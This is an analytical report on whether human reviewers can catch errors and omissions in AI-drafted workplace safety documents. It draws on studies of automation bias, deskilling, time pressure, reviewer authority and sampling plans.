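In most of these experiments the AI system gave a wrong answer. A draft hazard analysis can also omit hazards, and the closest medical equivalent is a cancer that the AI system fails to mark.

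Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

This effect is much weaker than the one Siddique assumed for safety engineering, where the reviewer keeps about 17% before any cut in time. It would still make AI-first work worse in Siddique's example, where the reviewer has to keep at least 67%. With 55%, the finished analysis would contain 81% of the issues, compared with 85% for the person alone. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

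The result also weakens a common argument for combining people with AI. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a hazard escapes only when both the person and the AI system miss it. If a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI system finds 70%, and their misses are independent, only 6% escape:

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

But if the person keeps just 55% of their ability to find what the AI system missed, about 17% escape:

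0.3 × (1 − 0.55 × 0.8) = 0.168

The person working alone would have missed 20%, so most of the expected benefit is lost. Recovering it requires the person to search before seeing the AI system's results.

Omissions also take more work to correct than false statements. A reviewer can delete a false line from a risk assessment in seconds, but adding a missing hazard means working out its causes, consequences and controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

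### Overseers who cannot see the pattern

Some faults are invisible in any single document. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who decided whom to hire or lend money to. It compared decisions made without AI, with a system designed to be fair, and with one designed only to be accurate. The system designed only to be accurate favoured men and Germans.

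Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, at 55% of cases for both, and that human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The professionals may have had little chance of noticing the problem, because a preference for men shows up only across many decisions. Safety reviewers face the same difficulty if an AI system regularly leaves night work out of its risk assessments. Each assessment might look reasonable to the person checking it, and only someone who compared fifty of them would see what was missing. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the outcomes of decisions made with AI and giving overseers data on their own performance. In a safety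 department, somebody would collect what reviewers find and tell them what they missed.

### What reduces automation bias, and what does not

One of the better-supported methods, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI system's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people use AI advice, lists forcing functions and second opinions among the methods with positive effects. It lists several kinds of explanation, and displays of the AI system's uncertainty, as having no effect.

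Forcing people to commit does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias. The methods did worst with people who take little pleasure in effortful thinking. In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI analysis first. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often found the most effective forcing methods frustrating or cumbersome. The maintenance worker's ten-minute list of energy sources is a commitment of this kind, but it may be short enough to tolerate.

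*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only if verifying the answer took less effort than doing the task. An explanation of why the lockout draft isolates the electricity would not meet that condition, because the reviewer would still have to search the press for other energy sources.

A model's reasoning can help people understand and accept a good answer without revealing the fault in a bad one, which could explain why two medical studies seem to disagree about explanations. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that showing doctors the model's reasoning did not stop biased answers from misleading them. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy by about 12 percentage points compared with no AI,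 while plain answers raised it by 5 points.

Warnings about AI error have a modest effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to sort pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI system gave advice that was systematically wrong about some samples. In an experiment with 175 students, telling people that the system was wrong 20% of the time protected them better against its errors than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and biases also helped. But in the last experiment, people given both the warning and the AI system still made more errors than people who had no AI.

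The most encouraging recent result comes from a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two doctors with AI training each evaluated six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

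The trial tested the cues together, so it does not show which one helped. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, since it showed doctors which recommendations to distrust. The light is less promising for hazards missing from the information all the models receive, because it could be green for a dangerous procedure.

An AI system can instead withhold advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found less harm from wrong advice but more missed cases. An employer who tried this with hazard studies would need to make sure reviewers did not take a blank entry to mean there was no hazard.

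### How AI can raise a weak reviewer's performance

Most of these experiments test what happens when AI is wrong. Supporters of AI can reply that it is often right, and that a weak reviewer gains more from its correct answers than they lose from its wrong ones.

A trial of doctors in Pakistan strongly supports this view. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors completed the study after training in AI. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, and both groups took about the same time. Both groups had the training, so the trial shows the benefit of access to the model rather than of the course.

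More skilled doctors may gain much less. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. In both trials the model alone did better than the doctors who used it, so the doctors must have rejected or failed to use some of its good advice. When an AI system is more accurate than the reviewer, trusting it too little can do as much harm as trusting it too much.

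AI can also help experts when it points to something they can check quickly. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists were also more accurate with AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, and the pathologists were misled into adopting its answer in only 12 of those.

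Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it directs attention to a specific finding that a clinician can inspect, and least when it gives a fluent conclusion that takes as much reasoning to verify as to reach. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the supervisor at the press factory might get more help from a chatbot by asking it for ten questions to put to the maintenance worker instead of a finished procedure. An inexperienced reviewer might not think to ask "Is there any stored pressure after the pump stops?", but the maintenance worker could answer it in a few seconds.

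Some safety professionals already use AI to review other people's documents. NEBOSH's *AI*, an article from the British safety examination board, describes how a practitioner named D'Arco uses several chatbots to check method statements and lifting plans for construction work in Norway. This saves hours of reading, which D'Arco spends on the safety of frontline workers. If the reviewer uses some of those hours to watch the lifts, they may find more hazards than by reading every page. The article does not measure whether the chatbots miss faults that a careful reader would catch.

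### From hospitals to hazard analysis

No published trial appears to have measured how many errors safety engineers find in faulty AI drafts. The medical results are the best substitute, but there are reasons to expect both larger and smaller effects in safety work.

Automation bias may be weaker when people are doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. A maintenance worker who will loosen the hose next has a strong reason to read the draft carefully.

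The trials also contained errors in many cases, three of six for the doctors in Pakistan and 12 of 40 for the radiologists. This error rate is far higher than that of most medical AI in practice, but it may be realistic for risk ratings, since the best models in the car-industry test by Wu and colleagues chose the wrong safety level about half the time.

Slow feedback, on the other hand, could make the effect larger in safety work, because people who rarely hear about their mistakes have little chance to learn how far to trust an AI draft. A doctor often learns within days that a diagnosis was wrong, but a faulty lockout procedure can go unnoticed for years.

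Safety reviewers will therefore probably follow some wrong AI advice even after training, though those who know the equipment will probably follow less of it. The medical percentages should not be used to predict how many errors reviewers will miss.

### Losing the skill, or never gaining it

People who stop writing hazard analyses may gradually lose the ability to judge them. The best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors have used AI to spot growths and then worked without it.

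Sánchez reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

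A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error includes a loss of about five percentage points, close to the Polish result.

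The seven inexperienced doctors improved from a rate of 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Afterwards, they showed no significant gain or loss once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, so the AI system had helped them without teaching them much. A smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), had a more hopeful result. It looked back at the unaided work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better.

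Colonoscopy is probably a lenient test of the worry that relying on AI erodes skill, because an endoscopist with AI still performs the whole examination and looks at the same screen. A junior safety adviser who asks a chatbot for a hazard study may never do the work itself, such as following a pipe, interviewing an operator or arguing about what happens when a valve sticks.

Juniors could also learn the AI system's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased system kept making its errors after they stopped using it. An adviser who has read two hundred drafts that treat presses as purely electrical hazards might start to think of them that way.

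Training may not correct this if AI also writes the training. *The New Training Gap Safety Leaders Aren't Watching* (Tobin, 2026) warns that AI-generated courses can look complete while missing site-specific hazards and procedures, and that quiz scores do not prove that workers can do a task safely. The article is an opinion piece, but the risk is plausible. If a chatbot leaves the accumulator out of both the lockout procedure and the course for its reviewers, the course will make them more confident in the wrong procedure.

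There is a case for letting beginners use AI. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that step-by-step guidance could let software developers with no safety training carry out a hazard analysis, freeing experts for the harder parts. It accepts, however, that the developers' analyses might be more superficial. An employer could have juniors write a few analyses each month themselves, then compare them with an AI draft. This would use some of the time that AI saves, but the employer will need someone who can check the drafts when the current experts retire.

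### The ThinkSHARP project

HSE's ThinkSHARP research on handing mental work to machines covers critical infrastructure and process industries such as chemical plants and refineries. In March, HSE (2026) invited engineering and safety professionals to complete an anonymous ten-minute survey about how they use AI to make decisions and solve problems. The company Emlyn Square ran the survey for HSE until 17 April, and respondents could volunteer for an interview. The money comes from a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

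The same partners had worked together before on SAFEHAZ, a project on safe AI in high-hazard environments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists it among 20 projects that received grants of up to £200,000.

Neither HSE nor Emlyn Square appears to have published any ThinkSHARP findings yet. The survey should show more clearly what professionals use AI for and whether they feel their own thinking has changed. It cannot establish how many errors they catch, because people do not know about the ones they missed. To measure that, the project would need to give some of its volunteers a hazard study with known omissions.

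### What safety bodies teach, and what the surveys measure

Professional bodies have so far mostly offered advice. The American Society of Safety Professionals set up an AI task force, and its chair, Johnson (2026), explains in *ASSP's AI Strategy* that the task force released a white paper on 19 February 2026 about the changing role of safety professionals. IOSH Magazine (2025), published for members of the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health in Britain, reported on a review that called for digital literacy and a "healthy suspicion" of information from AI chat tools. These aims are sensible, but neither body appears to require members to show that they can find the faults in an AI draft. The European Union's duty to support AI literacy does not set such a standard either.

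Surveys suggest that many people feel unprepared to use AI at work. Moore (2026), in *Many Professionals Are Using AI to Write Risk Assessments*, reports that 39% of employees and 28% of business leaders in the Astutis survey felt not very or not at all prepared. Burges Salmon's *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors?* reports that respondents to HSE's research on AI in industry also named lack of training as a difficulty. In a 2025 process safety survey covered by IT Brief UK, a third of organisations said they lacked the in-house expertise to use AI effectively.

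US safety leaders sound more confident. More than 80% of those surveyed by Wolters Kluwer (2026) and the National Safety Council said their organisation was mostly or fully ready to adopt AI. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and an organisation can be ready to buy software before its reviewers can check what the software writes.

Moore wants employers to pay for safety training instead of AI training, so that anyone who signs a document can tell whether it is fit for purpose. Astutis sells safety courses, so it would benefit from this advice. The radiology results still give the advice some support, since the people who knew the subject best were the hardest to mislead. But a general safety qualification does not teach anyone about a particular machine.

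All these surveys ask how prepared people feel, which is a poor measure of whether they can find a missing hazard. An employer could test that directly, much as Tufano and colleagues did with planted faults in computer code. The employer would start with a sound analysis of a familiar machine, remove one legal requirement and one hazard that only someone who had visited the machine would know about, have the reviewer check the altered copy, and then destroy that copy. A reviewer who found the missing requirement but not the missing hazard would need time on the shop floor more than another training course.

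## Whether reviewers have the time and authority to act

A reviewer who would notice at the machine that an AI draft omits a hazard still needs time to go there and the authority to keep the draft out of use. At many workplaces, it is unclear whether anyone reviews the AI drafts at all.

### Whether anyone reviews the drafts

The most direct evidence comes from TRADESAFE, a US company that sells lockout devices and other safety equipment. In September 2026 it surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. It published the results on 6 October, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026).

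Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports the results in most detail. Of the 399 respondents who could see how their workplace produces safety documents, 51% said it used generative AI to help write them. Only 49% of respondents said someone independently reviewed the AI drafts before use. The answers varied widely by job. Independent review was reported by 74% of company leaders, 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals.

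The 23% who reported independent review is a worrying figure because safety professionals are the people most likely to do such a review or know about it. But the other 77% did not necessarily say there was none. Some may not have known, or may have meant that only certain drafts are reviewed. EHS Today is careful to write that 77% "do not report" independent review, but it is less careful about accountability policies. Only 18% of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety documents. EHS Today reports that the other 82% say there is no such policy, although some of them may not know.

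Herbert Post, a vice president of TRADESAFE, told *Human Resources Director* that leaders may believe there is a check that workers do not see. Safety professionals may also define "independent" more strictly than leaders do. A safety manager who drafts a procedure with a chatbot and then reads it over knows that nobody else has checked it, but an executive who sees the manager's name at the bottom may count that as a review.

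The published accounts don't give the number of safety professionals in the sample or the wording of the question. If the sample included only 30 safety professionals, the 95% confidence interval around 23% would run from about 12% to 41%. Even 41% is well below the leaders' 74%, so the disagreement between the two groups is probably real.

The overall 49% is less reliable because it depends on how many people from each group answered. TRADESAFE also found that 76% of leaders but only 31% of frontline workers could see how safety documents are produced. If the figure of 399 people out of 514 comes from the same measure, frontline workers must have made up less than a third of the sample.

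In the survey, 36% of workers said they had found faults in AI-written safety documents, such as outdated rules, unclear instructions or missing steps. These faults vary greatly in seriousness, and the survey reports no comparable figure for human-written documents, which are also often vague and out of date.

Twenty percent of workers had witnessed an adverse outcome. Of all workers, 11% had seen a near miss, 7% a minor injury, 6% a failed inspection, 5% damage to property and 3% a serious injury. These add up to more than 20% because some people reported more than one kind.

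The 3% is not a reliable measure of how often AI drafts lead to serious injuries. About 21 million people work in US manufacturing and construction, so 3% would mean more than 600,000 witnesses. Yet no accident known to involve an AI-written safety document appears to have reached a court. Several workers can witness the same accident, and respondents decided for themselves whether the document had caused it. A few careless answers could also distort a figure this small.

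About a third of the workers surveyed (34%) said their company was adopting AI for safety work faster than it could properly oversee. This is rare direct evidence on whether oversight is keeping pace, although it records only workers' opinions.

### How long a check takes

If a team has 20 hours a week to review safety documents and receives 30 AI drafts a week, it can spend an average of 40 minutes on each. If a proper check, including a workplace visit, takes two hours, the team can check only ten drafts a week, leaving 20 unchecked.

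In 40 minutes, a reviewer can read a job hazard analysis carefully, look up the legal references and perhaps call the supervisor. The reviewer would not learn about the accumulator on the hydraulic press unless the supervisor happened to mention it.

If the team instead does ten proper checks a week and holds back the rest, 260 drafts will be waiting after 13 weeks. Supervisors who need a document will not wait that long. Checking everything would take 60 hours a week, so the team would have to hire another full-time person just to review.

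Corrections take up more of the team's time. Suppose a third of the drafts fail the check and each corrected version needs another hour. The average draft then takes two hours and 20 minutes, so the team can finish only eight or nine a week. A team that finds more faults will therefore approve fewer documents, and a manager who looks only at the number approved might think the team has become less productive.

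Safety teams can be very small. Brundage (2026), in *Making Safety Communication Understandable*, describes a ground beef plant in South Carolina where she and her boss support 350 employees. If the two of them each work 40 hours a week, they have less than 14 minutes a week per employee for everything they do, including training, inspections and accident investigations.

Managers could make the shortage worse by cutting the time for a whole job because drafting has become quick, as Siddique's model assumes. In *The False Comfort of Fast Compliance*, Tobin (2026) warns that AI's speed can create false confidence in documents that nobody has reviewed or tied to real hazard controls. Tobin's article is an opinion piece, and nobody seems to have published a case in which a manager shortened a safety review because drafting had become quicker.

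The closest example is probably nuclear licensing. In May 2025 a US presidential order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. AI was not the reason for the deadline, but the commission's reviewers now have a fixed period for their work while AI helps applicants write faster.

### Checking AI advice against the clock

Researchers have tested how people check AI advice when they have little time, though only on short visual tasks. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

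| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct answers that became wrong after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The first two rows support using AI, since rushed experts with AI were more accurate than unhurried experts without it. The last two rows show the risk, since experts who abandoned a correct answer ended up further from the truth when they were under the time limit, although the limit did not make them abandon correct answers more often. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one type of genetic test needs.

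Across both conditions, after seeing AI advice, experts changed 38 answers from correct to wrong and 29 from wrong to correct on the question that matters for the genetic test, even though their average error fell. Some of these changes would probably have happened without the advice, because people's estimates vary from day to day. The experts never repeated the task without AI, so the number is unknown.

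In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) report a larger experiment on people who had to confirm or overrule a machine. The participants, 129 members of the public, saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, they decided whether both photographs showed the same person. They then saw the answer from a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own answer.

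Seeing the system's answer raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's own accuracy. Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and in 14.8% after a ten-second look, so they relied on the system more when they had the least time to look.

When the system was wrong, its answer reduced participants' accuracy relative to their first answers by about 44% in the two-second condition and 31% in the ten-second condition. The difference between the conditions was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

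The most useful result for safety reviewers may be that the less sure people were of their first answer, the more often they gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one. Across all trials in which the system was wrong, Hua and colleagues found that people switched to its answer in 33% of trials where their first answer was a guess, but in only 7% where they had been definitely sure. A reviewer who has followed the pipes on the press has good reason to be sure about the accumulator, but one who vaguely remembers seeing a steel vessel there last year may defer to the AI system.

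Time limits also reduce what people can contribute without AI. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology got 73.2% of clinical questions right with no time limit and 49.6% with one. A rushed reviewer probably remembers fewer hazards to compare with the draft, even before the draft influences them.

None of these experiments tested whether people under time pressure notice something that an AI system has left out. The people and the AI system also had the same images, whereas a safety reviewer who is short of time and skips the visit has less information as well as less time to think.

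### Whether AI still saves time after corrections

Employers could give reviewers more time if AI saved enough of it elsewhere. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a paper on computer security teams, cites controlled studies in which AI saved about 14% of the time in customer support and 26% to 56% in software development. In one randomised trial, security analysts worked 22% to 26% faster with AI. The paper notes that this evidence does not isolate the effort of correcting wrong output, so its model assumes a penalty for failures, adding the time spent on the AI attempt to the time needed to redo the task.

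Reviewers often report that language models save them time. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) surveyed people who assessed research papers for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Of about 650 who had used language models, 76.3% said the models reduced the time they spent, while 12.5% said the models increased it. Most also said they had carefully verified what the models wrote.

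People's own reports of whether AI makes them faster can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. But the trial is still a good reason to time safety reviewers instead of asking them whether AI makes them faster.

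*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) reports interviews with regular users of language models. It concludes that a model saves time only if prompting it and checking and repairing its output take less time than the old way of working. One interviewee had stopped using models to find research papers because sorting the real references from the invented ones would take "as much time or more".

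The same comparison works for a lockout procedure. Suppose, as another invented example, that a maintenance worker takes three hours to write one by hand, mostly at the machine. An AI draft takes ten minutes to prompt and two hours to check properly, and if it fails, the worker has to write the procedure by hand anyway. AI saves 50 minutes on each draft that passes and adds two hours and ten minutes for each one that fails, so it saves time overall only if fewer than about 28% of drafts fail.

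That assumes the employer never asked a second person to check human-written procedures. If it did, the old process took five hours, and AI would save time unless nearly every draft failed. A company that relied on one knowledgeable author therefore has less to gain than one that already paid for an independent check. If the company with one author reports large savings, it has probably dropped the visit to the machine.

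### The power to reject a draft

The reviewer may visit the press, find the accumulator and reject the draft, but this will make no difference if the production manager can issue the procedure anyway. A reviewer needs the right to keep a document out of use until someone fixes it. Anyone who overrules the reviewer should have to record why, and should not be responsible for meeting the production schedule.

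The reviewer also needs access to the site. A safety adviser at head office might be free to reject any draft but have no travel budget, and a contractor might need the production manager's permission to enter the building. On a busy site, somebody may have to stop a press for half an hour so that the reviewer can look behind it.

Many companies have a policy called stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that looks dangerous. A 2013 US rule requires operators of offshore oil and gas platforms to have this policy and to let workers use it without fear of reprisal. The rule followed the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people. The crew already had the authority to stop work, and federal investigators listed their failure to do so after multiple warnings among the contributing causes.

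Stop-work authority is also a poor substitute for the power to reject a document. The offshore rule covers imminent danger, and a worker who uses it has usually noticed something wrong, such as a leak or an alarm. The fitter at the press would see a locked switch, a dead start button and a gauge at zero, so nothing would prompt them to stop. The reviewer has to act days earlier, when the only sign of danger is a missing line in a document and an objection is easier to dismiss as fussiness.

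Deadlines make it harder to object. TRADESAFE's *Why Workers Stay Silent About Safety Risks at Work* surveyed 503 US blue-collar workers. Those in non-union workplaces were more likely than those in unionised ones to report deadline pressure to bypass procedures, and they had less confidence in systems for reporting problems. Unionised workplaces may differ in other ways, such as size and industry, so this does not prove that unions caused the difference. But it suggests that the same written right to object may be more useful in some workplaces than in others.

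In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 prohibits employers from dismissing or otherwise penalising employees for carrying out safety work they have been assigned. In *Sinclair v Trackwork Ltd* (2020), a railway maintenance company told a supervisor to introduce a new safety procedure but did not tell his colleagues about this role. They complained that he was overcautious, and the company dismissed him because of the friction.

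The first tribunal accepted the company's reason, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed, because safety work naturally causes friction and an employer could otherwise get around the protection easily. A reviewer formally assigned by their employer to check AI drafts would have a good argument for the same protection, and a stronger one than a colleague who looks over a draft as a favour. This is a practical reason to put the assignment in writing.

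A reviewer without real authority may also take the blame. The TRADESAFE survey included a small experiment in which respondents read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. When the procedure was an unreviewed AI draft that led to a serious injury, 56% blamed company leaders or the safety department. When someone had reviewed the AI draft, 39% did. Human Resources Director does not report who received the rest of the blame, but the reviewer is an obvious candidate.

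The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame for a system they barely control. A company that adds a reviewer's signature without giving the reviewer time or power may reduce the blame on its leaders without making the fitter any safer.

### Independence from the schedule

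IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, gives a useful model of independence. It covers equipment such as the trip that shuts off fuel to an overheating furnace. People who assess whether such a system is safe enough must be independent of those who did the work, and the required degree of independence rises with the possible harm:

| Worst likely consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
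|---|---|
| Minor injury | A separate person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | A separate person or a separate department |
| Several deaths | A separate department or a separate organisation |
| Very many deaths | A separate organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the standard favours the more independent one if the design is complex or new, or if the company has little experience with anything similar. An employer that has just started using AI for hazard studies would arguably meet the last condition.

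The standard does not apply to a lockout procedure, but its table could help an employer decide who should check one. A mistake about the accumulator could kill one fitter, so the table would require at least a separate person to check the procedure. A maintenance worker from another shift, who had no part in the draft, could do this well. But if that worker and the supervisor both report to the production manager, pressure to keep to the schedule could still affect the check. A reviewer from a separate department would avoid that problem but may know less about the press. The maintenance worker could therefore do the inspection while a safety manager outside production decides whether to accept the procedure.

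The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's lockout standard already requires employers to inspect their lockout procedures at least once a year. The inspector must be an employee who is authorised to carry out lockouts but does not use the procedure under inspection, which combines practical knowledge with some independence. The rule applies whether or not AI wrote the procedure. Its weakness is that a faulty AI draft could be in use for almost a year before anyone inspects it.

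Boeing shows how hard it is for reviewers to stay independent of the company that employs them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that aircraft meet safety rules. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to carry out the checks without being influenced by the company's commercial interests.

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an expert panel to examine this arrangement, among other things. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees, which left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. It found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

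In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that one of the authorised staff had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with the standards, and that a Boeing employee then pressured this person to sign it off so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. By this account, the staff member was pressured to sign despite having the competence to find a problem and the formal authority to refuse.

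The FAA has kept the system. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years, and in late September it began letting Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The agency evidently thinks employees can do this work with enough supervision. Most reviewers of AI-written safety documents have no regulator to back them, so their independence depends more on who sets their pay and who can overrule them.

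### How skill, time and authority combine

A reviewer stops a faulty draft only if they examine it properly, recognise the fault and make the rejection stick. In the invented team with 30 drafts a week, the reviewers have time to examine a third of them properly. Suppose that on those visits they recognise 80% of serious omissions, and that managers overrule half of the rejections. The share of serious omissions that the team keeps out of use is then:

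1/3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.13

This leaves out the faults that a quick read might catch in the other 20 drafts, but those are unlikely to include a hazard that is visible only on site. The same formula shows what the company would gain by improving one condition at a time:

| Change | Share of serious omissions stopped |
|---|---|
| No change | 13% |
| Training raises recognition from 80% to 95% | 16% |
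| Managers stop overruling valid rejections | 27% |
| Reviewers have time for all 30 drafts | 40% |
| Both more time and no overruling | 80% |

All the values are invented, and a team of novices would gain far more from training than this one does. But the example shows why a course alone may do little for skilled reviewers. The company would gain three percentage points, but for every 20 hours the reviewers spent in class, it would lose the time to check ten drafts.

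The three conditions also affect one another, and multiplying them doesn't account for this. Reviewers who see managers overrule half of their rejections may stop making the visits, because a two-hour check that changes nothing feels wasted. Reviewers who never have time to visit will gradually know less about the plant. And a reviewer with plenty of authority but little knowledge of the press might reject good procedures, which would give managers a reason to take that authority away.

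An employer can check its own records for signs that reviewers lack time or authority. If a reviewer approves every draft, the drafts may be excellent, or the reviewer may lack the time to find faults or the power to act on them. Planting a few errors in the drafts would help the employer tell which explanation is right. If the reviewer finds the errors but the documents go into use anyway, giving the reviewer more training will not help.

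### When checking a sample is enough

Many employers would object that reviewing every draft in full is neither possible nor sensible. Companies have never checked an assessment of office chairs as carefully as one for work inside a chemical tank. If reviewers must give every draft the same attention, they waste hours on trivial documents and have too few left for those that cover dangerous work. It would be better to check a sample of the low-risk drafts and spend the hours saved at the machines. Safety professionals seem open to such savings. In the VelocityEHS survey that Canadian Occupational Safety covered, 76% believed AI could meaningfully reduce their administrative burden.

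This is a good argument, and for the invented team it leads to a workable plan. Suppose six of the 30 weekly drafts cover jobs that could kill or permanently injure someone. Checking all six properly takes 12 hours. The remaining eight hours are enough to check four of the other 24, which the team should choose at random so that supervisors cannot predict which ones will be checked.

If one in ten of the low-risk drafts has a significant fault, the team has about an 80% chance of finding at least one faulty draft within four weeks. In that time, about eight other faulty documents will have gone into use. An employer could reasonably accept this if the worst result is a strained back or a form that someone has to redo, but not for lockout procedures, because a single unchecked procedure might kill the first person who follows it.

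Sampling also works only if the documents in a group are similar. AI drafts that share a prompt and a template will often share faults, so four careful checks can reveal a lot about the other 20. They reveal much less about hazards specific to one machine. The team could check the procedures for nine presses, find nothing wrong, and miss a hazard on the tenth, the only press with an accumulator.

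The plan also depends on sorting the drafts correctly. A person who knows the plant should do this, based on the job itself rather than the AI system's description of it. In car-industry tests by Wu and colleagues, models put about 15% of the hazards that needed special safety measures in the lowest category. If the AI system sorted the drafts and made errors at that rate, nearly one of the team's six dangerous drafts each week would end up in the group that mostly goes unreviewed. A simple rule may be enough for the person sorting, such as a full check for any job with stored energy, work at height or entry into a tank.

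Software can help reviewers choose what to examine within a document. In the *U-Lens* (2026) experiment, people could check only five statements in a long AI answer. With ordinary confidence markings, they used an average of 1.75 checks on correct statements. With a tool that gave better cues about uncertainty, that average fell to 0.13, and they finished the whole task in about 22 minutes instead of 29.

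*VArify* (2026) describes a checking tool for food science that takes a similar approach. Users start with an overview of the evidence and open the details only where something looks doubtful. The paper warns that simply adding more checking features might shift the burden onto users. Both tools direct people to doubtful parts of what an AI system has written or retrieved, so they are more useful for finding errors in that material than hazards missing from it.

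Another option is to send experts the items on which several models disagree, as *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) does for sorting large collections of text. This would miss any hazard that all the models overlook. Review time is also hard to budget. In the same paper, one expert spent 26 minutes on an editing task that took the other 81. If a company allows every reviewer 40 minutes, some may finish a thorough check while others get only halfway through.

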